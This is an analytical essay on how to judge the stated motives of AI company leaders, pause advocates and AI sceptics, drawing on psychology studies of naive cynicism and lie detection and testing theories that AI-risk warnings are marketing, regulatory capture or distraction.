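# How to Interpret the Stated Motives of AI Developers, Pause Advocates and AI Sceptics

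## The three groups and what a motive is

Three loose groups do most of the public arguing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers build the most capable systems. Pause advocates want that work halted or slowed until certain conditions hold. AI sceptics think that other people exaggerate AI's abilities, its rate of progress or its dangers. Members of all three groups publicly explain their motives, and their opponents reply that the explanation hides another motive, usually money. Interpreting a stated motive means working out how much of the explanation to believe. This takes some knowledge of the people involved and some care with words, because "they're only in it for the money" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

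### Who is arguing

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a test about jobs. Other people use looser tests, and NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) points out that there is no agreed threshold. Two people who disagree about whether AGI is close may therefore both be sincere but mean different things by it. Superintelligence is the next step up, AI that far outdoes everybody at nearly every mental task.

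Among the developers, Sam Altman runs OpenAI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives his goal as putting general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. He told a Stanford audience that his business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and that "we really meant it" (McDowell, 2026). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he has spent twelve years on AI because it could dramatically raise the quality of human life.

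The best-known pause advocates are probably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international agreement to stop superintelligence, and MIRI has published a draft modelled on the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Michael Trazzi, who founded the protest movement Stop The AI Race, wants Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate such a ban, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Pause advocates differ in how much AI development they want to stop. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build it safely and keep it under democratic control. (GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the industry has long since built more powerful models.) The *Statement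 on Superintelligence*, a public petition, asks only for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind today's AI, is the most prominent sceptic. He says he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says he fears "capture and centralized control of AI" and wants to prevent it. He also doubts the more excited claims about AI's abilities. When Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours. Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, wants engineers to make AI safer by fixing faults one at a time, as they did with aeroplanes, and objects to rules that would block free models.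 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wants investors to look harder at the finances. In Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, he doubts that the companies buying large numbers of chips can make a profit from them.

These labels describe positions, and one person can hold two of them. Amodei sells AI and also argues that the industry must improve its models more slowly, though he says he does not mean halting training. LeCun runs an AI company, AMI Labs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that he predicted a "big bubble explosion" while raising $1 billion for the company. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, which both sell AI courses.

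Each group faces a standard accusation about its motives. Critics say developers promote fear for their own gain. In the version Ng gives in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), talk of extinction brings publicity, impresses investors and persuades governments to shut out cheaper rivals. Pause advocates are accused of serving their funders or a creed. LeCun makes a similar charge against people in AI safety generally, who he says "usually have an agenda to push", namely that of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. Sceptics are accused of wanting attention or protecting a business. Alexander (2026) hints at the second motive in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, remarking in a parenthesis that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

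### Motive, stated reason, interest, belief, sincerity

A surgeon tells a patient with a bad knee that he should have it replaced. She earns a fee for every replacement she performs. Should he trust her?

Her *stated reason* is the one she gives him, that the new joint will end the pain. Her *interest* is whatever she stands to gain or lose, here the fee and, if the operation goes badly, her reputation. An interest may or may not move the person who has it. Her *motive* is the goal that does move her to recommend the operation, whether or not she states it or knows it herself. Her *belief* is what she takes to be true about the knee, for instance that surgery will help it more than six months of exercises. Her statement is *sincere* if she believes it when she makes it, even if it is false and even if believing it suits her.

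The patient can hear the stated reason and find out about the fee. The other three are in the surgeon's head, so the patient has to infer them.

Suppose the surgeon honestly thinks the knee needs replacing and is also glad of the money. If both influence her advice, she has mixed motives, which is ordinary and not fraudulent. The fee made the difference if, on a flat salary, she would have prescribed exercises instead, but not if she would still have advised surgery. This test can fail, though, because the state of the knee and the fee might each have been enough to persuade her without the other. Then there is no single "real" motive to uncover, and an argument about which one it was can't be settled.

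The fee can also influence what the surgeon believes. A surgeon who has earned well from knee replacements for twenty years may have come to weigh the studies in their favour without noticing. This is motivated reasoning, and she is still sincere. A patient who considers only whether she is lying will correctly conclude that she isn't, and may still have an operation he did not need.

The surgeon makes one claim about the knee (it needs replacing) and at least implies another about herself (that is why she is recommending it). She could believe the first but know the second is false because she raised the subject today to fill an empty slot in her diary. Someone who calls her insincere should therefore say which claim they mean. This distinction matters a good deal for AI. A *cynical reading* is the claim that a speaker does not believe the stated reason and gives it for gain, and an accuser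 needs evidence for both parts.

Many accusations that sound cynical are not cynical readings in this sense. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei is "completely deluded". This attacks Amodei's judgement but concedes that he believes what he says. Ng's charge is much closer to a cynical reading, since he calls the extinction talk an effective tactic for convincing investors. The two sceptics also disagree about whether the warnings are good publicity, with Ng calling them "great PR" and LeCun "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a weaker claim than Ng, that such warnings *can double* as a pitch. This is a claim about their effect, and an entirely sincere warning could have the same effect.

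People can also share a belief but have different motives. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives Amodei's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome as 10 to 25 per cent, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton calls all such figures gut feeling, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. Still, the two men hold roughly the same belief, yet Amodei runs an AI company and Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people full time. Proof that Amodei fears disaster would therefore not explain why he builds AI. His stated reason is that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and an analyst has to assess that reason separately.

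Interests are the easiest of the five to document, so accusers tend to start there. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies' leaders "have to gain" from their warnings. The question is fair, but their interests seldom all favour the same outcome. According to Africanews' *US: Protesters demand human control over AI* (2026), Anthropic had sold shares to the public by November 2026 and OpenAI had reportedly postponed its own flotation until 2027. If Ng is right, alarm helps such companies raise money. But Axios also describes shareholders and investors pressing them to build fast, and those people would lose from a real slowdown. LeCun's interests are also mixed, since a crash among his rivals might send investors to him or put them off AI altogether. Pause advocates have far less money at stake. PauseAI puts its spending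 at under $600,000 over three years, in more than 15 countries, though a paid organiser's salary does depend on donors staying worried.

### Whose motive?

Unlike the surgeon, a company is made up of thousands of people, so nobody can test a claim about what "OpenAI wants" until it is clear whose motives the claim refers to.

Alexander retells a story from the *New Yorker* about OpenAI in 2017. Amodei, who still worked there, had hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, as policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI companies. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept coming back to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory, and Alexander uses it to defend Amodei, so the details may favour one side. But if even two people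 in that meeting had different goals, "OpenAI's motive in 2017" has no clear meaning.

The difficulty has grown with the company. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, and that investors with a share in the profits now sit on its board. Two months after that report, Altman wrote that OpenAI has a responsibility to prevent catastrophic harm, and that he expects periods when it must solve serious safety problems with governments "before proceeding further with our work". The company may be hypocritical, but the board approved the mission statement and the chief executive wrote the essay, and they may have had different reasons. Founders may want a cure for cancer or a place in history. Staff may hold valuable shares and still be frightened. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that employees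 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, have sought counselling over the harm their work might do. Investors want a return, and a lobbyist may only want one clause removed from a bill. A claim about motive has to name the person or body and the act before evidence can bear on it, for example that the board approved a release because its investors wanted revenue before the flotation.

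People also say "the company wants growth" as shorthand for what its ownership, pay and voting rules will push almost anyone in charge to do. This shorthand is reasonable, and those rules often predict a company's future better than anyone's private feelings do. Some philosophers go further and hold that a well-organised group can have beliefs and goals of its own. But a pay scheme has no beliefs, and facts about it cannot settle whether Altman means what he writes.

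The same goes for movements. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes Chris, a 33-year-old marcher who gave no surname and wants a moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely. "They serve their funders" might conceivably be true of a campaign's head office, but it is hard to see how it could be true of him.

### What the answer is for

How much an analyst needs to know about motives depends on the job. Someone trying to predict what Anthropic will do if its rivals refuse to slow down needs to know both what motivates its decision-makers and who can overrule them. Amodei has committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, whatever its rivals do, but the further steps in his plan depend on other companies and on governments. Even a reader who is certain that he is sincere doesn't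 know what Anthropic's new shareholders will tolerate.

Deciding how far to take someone's word is a separate task, and it matters most when outsiders can't check the claim, as with a company's account of what its own systems did in a private test. In such cases, the speaker needs good judgement as well as sincerity. When outsiders can check a claim, they should, and the speaker's motive then matters little. For example, Marcus supports his view that AI has so far done little for productivity with a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers. Anyone can check his claim against the study, regardless of what he may gain from appearing on television.

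Motive matters least in judging a policy proposal. Amodei's reasons for suggesting evaluators inside AI companies have no bearing on whether those evaluators would catch broken commitments. Suspicion about motives can still help readers decide what to read closely. Someone who shares Ng's worry about regulatory capture (rules that come to serve the companies they ought to restrain) should look at what a draft law would do to freely available models. If it would cripple them for no gain in safety, that is a good objection to the law even if its drafters meant well.

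## How judgements of motive go wrong

Psychologists have studied how well people judge each other's motives, often by comparing people's guesses about others with what those others say about themselves. The participants were mostly students, couples, voters and online volunteers, and none of the experiments concerned AI, but the same mistakes are easy to recognise in the AI dispute. People are too suspicious of others' motives, particularly those of opponents, but they are also too trusting when nothing has made them wary.

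### Too much suspicion

In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood. According to the newsletter Experimental History, 63 per cent said they would do it for nothing and 73 per cent for $15, a difference that could easily be chance. The students guessed that 32 per cent of their peers would agree to do it for nothing and 62 per cent for $15. They expected the money to sway about 30 in every 100 of their peers, but in their own answers it swayed only about 10.

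The original sample was small. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment, under a plan registered in advance, with 800 people in the United States and 799 in the United Kingdom. Both groups overestimated the effect of payment by a little under 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). They also overestimated how far people's views on smoking rules depend on whether they smoke, by 0.75 and 0.84 standard deviations.

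The blood study is flawed because it compares guesses with what people *say* they would do. Only about 3 per cent of people actually donate, so even the "cynical" guess of 32 per cent was far too high as a forecast of conduct. One reader of Experimental History argues that the students were realistic about others and vain about themselves, and the study can't rule this out. The smoking result is more reliable because the participants were guessing at opinions, which a survey can measure directly.

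The heads of AI companies are not a random sample of the public. Experimental History argues that rewards mainly attract the people who care most about them, and gives the example of Wells Fargo, a bank that pushed its staff to sell each customer several products. Staff opened fake accounts in customers' names, and the bank fired employees who refused or complained. An experiment on ordinary people can't show that executives who have come through a contest for billions of dollars care as little about money as blood donors do, so I think it's fair to draw only a narrower conclusion from it.

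A first guess about how strongly money motivates other people is likely to be too high, so it should not count as evidence of their motives.

Miller (2001) argues in *The norm of self-interest* that people in Western cultures also talk as though they care more about material gain than they do, because those cultures treat self-interest as something that does and should drive behaviour. If he is right, an executive who says "it's just business" may be misreporting his motives too, and his statement isn't automatically more honest than a claim to be acting on ideals.

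Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, asked married couples, video game enthusiasts, debaters and darts players to divide up responsibility for good and bad things they had done jointly, and to predict how others would divide it. According to PsyBlog's *Naive Cynicism In Psychology*, each spouse took responsibility for some of the good events and some of the bad ones, in roughly equal measure. People tended to expect more bias from others than the others showed. Benforado and Hanson (2008), in *Naive Cynicism*, applied the idea to policy debates. Naive cynicism starts from each person's conviction that they are unbiased. If I believe I see the facts as they are and you disagree with me, I conclude that something is distorting your view, and your salary is an obvious explanation.

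Opponents judge each other more harshly still. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivates a party when it gets into conflict. On a scale from 1 to 7, those asked about their own party rated love of its own people (4.47) above hatred of the other side (3.63), while those asked about the opposing party rated hatred (4.56) above love (3.53). Samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians showed the same pattern when they explained why people supported bombing or rocket fire, although Palestinians rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love. In a further sample of 498 Israelis, those who most attributed Palestinian violence to hatred tended to be less willing to negotiate. The correlation was modest (−0.23) and doesn't show which attitude led to the other.

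Waytz and colleagues then asked 331 Democrats and Republicans to judge the opposing party, and offered some of them money for accuracy. Those not offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those offered money rated them at 4.35 and 4.70. The result doesn't establish that the money corrected an error, because the researchers could compare opponents' views of a party only with its members' account of themselves, which may be flattering. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not a proven mistake. The offer did not significantly change participants' willingness to negotiate.

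Hughes and Stewart (2025) say in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* that it took about a decade for anyone to replicate the basic finding. They surveyed 635 Democrats and Republicans, then another 641, and surveyed the second group again three months later. The asymmetry was large each time. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but no better of their own party's. Hughes and Stewart did not test the effect of payment, so the evidence for that effect still comes from the 331 people in the earlier experiment.

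These findings fit the AI dispute only loosely, because its factions accuse each other of greed and vanity more often than hatred. But the result about threat may still apply. A pause advocate thinks a developer might get everyone killed, and LeCun thinks regulation encouraged by such fears might give a few companies control of AI. People who feel that threatened are probably poor judges of each other's motives.

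Developers are at an extra disadvantage because they say they are doing good and also make money from it. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave 501 Americans a story about the owner of a department store chain who spent several million dollars to attract customers. In one version he gave the money to a children's hospital for the publicity, and in another he bought advertising. Participants rated him lower for the donation (5.28 against 6.76 on a nine-point scale) and thought him more deceptive (5.06 against 3.36), although only the donation helped sick children. When the researchers reminded other participants what else he could have done with the money, they rated the donor higher than the advertiser (6.56 against 5.58).

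The participants' verdict was partly excusable, because the story says the owner gave for publicity, which made his gift look more generous than it was. An AI company that talks about curing diseases deserves the same verdict only if someone shows that the talk is insincere. But the reminder is useful. Before marking a company down for profiting from a good deed, an analyst can use it to ask what a company without such ideals would have done with the money.

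### Too much trust

Suspicious people can still be easy to fool. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

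A verdict of "he's lying" is weak evidence. Judges reached it for 47 per cent of the lies and 39 per cent of the truths, so it was only 1.2 times as likely for a lie as for a truth. Practice doesn't seem to help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis of individual judges by Bond and DePaulo, in which experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best scored about 75 per cent, no better than the luckiest guesser would have done.

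*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) discusses one explanation, which is that people judge by a false picture of how liars behave. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. The 54 per cent figure comes from people who had to judge on the spot, and an analyst with time to read company accounts and old emails can do better. But the figure does apply to watching an interview, so when Hassabis told his Stanford audience that "we really meant it", they could not have learned much from his face.

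Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, proposed truth-default theory to explain why people accept so many lies. According to the theory, listeners usually take a statement as true without considering the alternative, and become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as a contradiction, a warning from somebody else or an obvious motive to lie. Levine thinks this habit is sensible because most people are honest most of the time, and a small number of people tell a large share of the lies.

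Some arithmetic supports Levine. If nine statements in ten are honest, someone who believes everything will be right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who tries to spot the liars, and does it as well as Bond and DePaulo's judges, will be right about 60 per cent of the time. But the believer accepts every lie, which benefits liars who seem frank and give no cause for doubt. Levine also holds that some people look honest whether or not they are. Listeners generally catch the liars among them later, through documents, witnesses or confessions, as the public did with the tobacco companies.

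The psychologist Chris Street disagrees that belief is a default. He has proposed that people make an informed guess from what they know of the situation, so they would expect more lies from a used-car dealer than from a neighbour. On either theory, a visible motive to lie makes people less trusting, which may be why the same reader can make both mistakes. Someone who dislikes AI companies doubts Altman from the start but may accept a campaigner's account of a private meeting without question. An engineer at OpenAI may trust Altman and doubt the campaigner.

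Too much suspicion is probably harder to unlearn than too much trust, because someone who trusts a cheat often finds out eventually, while someone who refuses to deal with people never learns which of them would have kept their word.

### Bulverism, and when motive matters

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that nobody needs to refute an argument, because they can just assume that the other person is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis called this *Bulverism*, and objected that one has to show that somebody is wrong before explaining why. The father's claim about triangles is true whatever his motive for making it.

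Philosophers call the wider mistake the *genetic fallacy*, which means judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. A claim's origin can still affect how much weight it deserves. Suppose the surgeon with the fee would recommend a new knee to every patient. Then her recommendation carries no information about this patient's knee, and he should ignore it. But the knee may still need replacing, and a Bulverist would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't.

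If the surgeon shows her patient a scan, he can take it to another surgeon, and her fee stops mattering. If she says instead that in her experience knees like his never recover, she is giving *testimony*, a claim that the listener has to take on trust. Her fee then matters, and so do her competence and her record with other patients.

Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is closer to testimony, because readers can check little besides his credibility. It is reasonable to ask what he gains from the estimate and how good his earlier forecasts were. But anyone can check LeCun's point that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and consider whether it shows that superintelligence hasn't arrived, and his stake in AMI Labs has no bearing on either question.

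Someone with a stake in the outcome can mislead without saying anything false, by publishing the three tests that went well and leaving out the other seventeen. A reader who checks only the three will find nothing wrong, so a motive is a good reason to ask what is missing. With Marcus and the Bank of England survey, a careful reader would look for other studies of AI and productivity, and should then change their mind based on what those studies found.

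### Four mistakes about AI

Analysts who think money explains everything make bad forecasts. When LeCun was raising money for an AI company, he had an obvious reason to tell investors that AI was a safe investment, but he predicted a crash. Critics who suspect him of protecting his business can explain this afterwards by saying that he wanted to draw investors away from his rivals. They may be right, but their theory would have fitted equally well if he had praised the market, so they could not have used it to predict which he would do.

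Suspicion also leads people to dismiss evidence because of who supplied it. LeCun's remark about the agenda of people in AI safety encourages listeners to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares certainly have an agenda, since they want a treaty. But their book sets out their reasons, and a reader can look for weak steps in the argument without knowing anything about their funding. Alexander's aside about LeCun's company treats LeCun in a similar way. It gives readers a fair reason to be cautious about taking LeCun's word, but it doesn't answer his arguments.

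Another mistake is to assume that everyone in a group has the same motive. Ng's complaint is about businesses, but some people extend it to claim that the whole AI safety movement is a corporate plot, a view that Alexander's essay opposes in its title. If the movement were corporate marketing, PauseAI would be unlikely to call for a halt to the companies' next products.

The last mistake is to hold a theory that nothing could refute. In their 2011 paper *No Good Deed Goes Unquestioned*, Critcher and Dunning describe "cynical reconstruals" that maintain people's belief in the power of self-interest. A psychology blog at Colby College gives the example of someone who says they do community service to help their community, and a listener who assumes they want to look moral. Critics of OpenAI could likewise read the removal of safety language from its mission statement as putting profit first,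 and Altman's later promises about safety as good publicity, which also serves profit.

A company's warning and its silence can't both be evidence of cynicism. Suppose 80 per cent of cynical companies would warn the public about their products, compared with 60 per cent of sincere ones. A warning is then weak evidence of cynicism. But silence is evidence against it, because only 20 per cent of cynical companies would keep quiet, compared with 40 per cent of sincere ones. A critic may choose other numbers, but if either response is evidence of cynicism, the other must be evidence against it.

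The standard accusations against pause advocates and AI sceptics have the same fault, which is that no member of either group could ever be cleared. Pause advocates with donors are accused of serving their funders, and those without donors are accused of serving a creed. Sceptics with a company are said to be protecting it, and those without one are said to want attention.

Admirers can also treat opposite actions as evidence of the same motive. If Anthropic slows down, they credit its conscience. If it speeds up, they cite Amodei's argument that somebody worse would otherwise build powerful AI first. An admirer who accepts both explanations isn't testing whether Amodei is sincere. To test that, she would have to say, before Anthropic's next big decision, what she would expect the company to do if he were insincere.

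## Turning a suspicion into claims that can be tested

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shared an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI "czar", quoted Clark on X and wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

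Sacks's post leaves open whether he thinks Clark is afraid. If Clark made the fear up, his private messages should reveal that, but they would show no pretence if he is afraid and his employer also happens to profit. "It's all marketing" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean that the warnings are lies, that they are exaggerated, or only that they are good for business. Nobody can test the accusation until the accuser specifies which meaning they intend.

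### Five explanations of one sentence

Clark may simply be *sincere*. The evidence frightened him, and he would have said so if he had worked at a university.

He may be *sincere but shaped by interest*. He is afraid, but years at a company that presents itself as the careful one have led him to weigh the evidence differently than he would have elsewhere.

He may have *mixed motives*, meaning that the evidence alone was enough to frighten him and he also liked what the essay would do for Anthropic. In that case, the interest affects his decision to publish but not what he believes.

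He may hold a *sincere belief exaggerated for effect*. He is uneasy, and writes "deeply afraid" because nobody passes a law about unease.

Or he may make a *statement he does not believe*. He isn't afraid, but says he is because the company gains from it. Only this last explanation is fully cynical, though exaggeration comes close, since the speaker doesn't believe the strong version of what he says.

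Exaggeration and shaped belief are easy to confuse. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of lawyers who overstate their chances in court to win concessions from the other side, but whose clients need an objective estimate to decide whether to settle. A lawyer who tells the other side she has an 80 per cent chance of winning, but tells her client 50, is exaggerating. If she tells them both 80 and the true figure is 50, she has probably come to believe her own exaggeration.

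The explanations lead to different expectations about when people speak, what they tell different audiences, what they give up and how consistent their statements are over time.

| Explanation | Timing | Audience | Cost | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The warning follows new evidence about AI, convenient or not | Colleagues, investors and the public hear much the same | The speaker gives things up to act on it | The view changes with the evidence, even when the change hurts |
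| Sincere but shaped by interest | The view forms or hardens after the speaker acquires a stake | Everyone hears the same, because the speaker believes it | The speaker accepts some losses but finds reasons why the biggest are unnecessary | The speaker demands more proof of unwelcome facts than of welcome ones |
| Mixed motives | The concern is steady, but the speaker airs it at useful moments | The content stays the same and the emphasis varies | The speaker accepts losses up to a point | Among remedies that would work, the speaker prefers the one that pays |
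| Sincere belief exaggerated for effect | The language peaks when lawmakers or investors are about to decide | Private estimates are milder than public ones | The speaker gives up what the milder belief would justify | The direction holds steady but the strength varies |
| Statement not believed | The warning starts when there is something to gain and stops afterwards | The warning disappears in private | The speaker gives up nothing, or only what comes back as profit | The speaker's own plans assume that the warning is false |

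A single piece of evidence usually separates some explanations of a stated motive but not others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90 per cent of executives who believe their warnings would repeat them to colleagues in private, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. A private message repeating the warning is then nine times as likely if the executive believes it. But executives whose interest has shaped their belief would also repeat the warning 90 per cent of the time, so the message can't show whether the belief is a fair reading of the evidence.

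Sincerity and mixed motives are probably the hardest to tell apart, because a sincere person and one with mixed motives act differently only when the belief and the interest would lead to different actions. An analyst has to find such a case or wait for one. Until then, it's better to leave the question open than to choose the more flattering or the more damning explanation.

The table applies equally well to Sacks, a venture capitalist who says that state rules are damaging start-ups. He may have concluded this from the evidence, or his work may have made him notice the harm rules do more readily than the harm they prevent. He may also think the rules are a moderate nuisance and have written "frenzy" because he was posting on X. A pause advocate's interest might be a donor-funded salary, and a sceptic's might be a rival company or a following.

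### What the warnings are supposed to achieve

Critics who think warnings about AI's dangers serve a hidden purpose disagree about which purpose. Andrew Ng alone has suggested several, including publicity, investors' money and protection from cheaper rivals. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he adds that fear lets a company present its own product as the safe one. He also says it can create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply with new rules, and that a backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian safety law, has this conflict of interest.

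These are interests, and Ng writes that a specific person's motivations are "hard to guess", which is why he usually argues about what a policy would do. He also describes people who start with mild warnings, enjoy the praise, become more alarmist and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said; such people may sincerely believe all of it.

The *advertising* theory is that warnings make the product look powerful. As Serazio puts it, "if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". There is a good case for it. Investors can't easily judge an unreleased model, and they have learned to discount boasts. They may more readily believe an admission that the model is frightening, because it sounds reluctant.

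But companies in other dangerous industries have played down their risks. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) notes that nuclear firms always did this with accidents. If advertising danger sold products, one of these companies would probably have tried it. A defender of the theory could reply that a reactor's risk of meltdown doesn't indicate how much electricity it generates, whereas an AI able to outwit its makers could also do a great deal of paid work. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on a link between danger and usefulness that is peculiar to AI, and critics who give this reply should say so.

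Critics have often aimed this charge at Elon Musk. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation, "so the conspiracy ultimately falls flat". The survey should instead compare the date of the donation with the date Musk first had AI to sell, because he could have had the motive before anyone accused him of it.

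A related theory is that the warnings help companies justify high spending, particularly before they sell shares to the public. Serazio asks what all that capital could be paying for, if not the most powerful technology in history. A useful but ordinary tool might not justify the expense. But he also points out that the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause came before hundreds of billions of dollars of the investment. The need to justify that money therefore can't explain why the warnings began. It might explain why they have become louder, although improvements in AI might also explain that.

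Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term *criti-hype*, which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. The critic accepts the seller's claims about what the product can do, but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which had Vinsel as a guest, applied the term to AI doom.

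Assuming that a technology works can do practical harm. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* discusses software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which would require the software to work. A law based on that fear would have missed people harmed when the software fails, such as job applicants it misjudges. Campaigners for a ban then got the act to concentrate on the harms people actually suffer.

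Criti-hype is a charge about what criticism does, so a sincere critic can be guilty of it. It can apply to people who warn that AI is about to take everybody's job as well as to those who fear extinction, because both may be relying on the same sales claims. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained in 2024 that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology but prefer to study newly hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

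The *regulatory capture* theory, which Sacks holds, is that frightened governments will write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The Conversation made this case in 2023. Rivals could copy ChatGPT because almost everything needed to build it was in published research, and according to a memo supposedly leaked from Google, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a defence against competitors. Altman then suggested at the White House that the government should license those it trusted to train AI. Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival company Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat".

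Of the theories, this one has the best-supported claim about interest, because it identifies a rule, who benefits from it and how they could gain. It also makes a prediction that anyone can check against the text of a bill. A company seeking regulatory capture should favour fixed costs that fall on everyone, such as a licence fee, and resist exemptions for small firms. If it supports a bill that binds the largest companies and spares start-ups, that counts against the theory. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks holds Anthropic "principally responsible" for the wave of state regulation. Even if that is true, he would still have to show that the rules favour Anthropic.

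The *distraction* theory is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that it has this effect, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the European group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the distraction is also a strategy. He says AI executives protect themselves by pointing to future dangers. He compares them to the tobacco executives who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. The European Commission's 2021 documents on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society, but in September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and then praised their voluntary rules. By Kayser-Bril's account, she was pushing to water down the AI Act a few months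 later.

The order of events fits his theory, but it also fits sincerity. The warnings of spring 2023 came while the EU was negotiating its law, and just after ChatGPT had astonished many people, including some who build AI. Kayser-Bril also notes that Musk and other executives asked for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. This is decent evidence about those executives, but poor evidence about people who signed only the statement of May 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction a global priority but not for anyone to stop. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and pushed ahead with it than that they secretly agreed on it. The explanation he favours is compatible with mixed motives.

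### Do the warnings distract anyone?

Part of the distraction theory can be tested by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it on 10,800 people in three preregistered online studies. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

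The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They didn't make people think it was less capable of causing present harms. That rating also rose, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

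One result did favour the distraction theory. In May, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger June study found no such drop. A handful of headlines probably doesn't stop the public worrying about present harms, and any effect too small for these studies to detect is unlikely to matter much.

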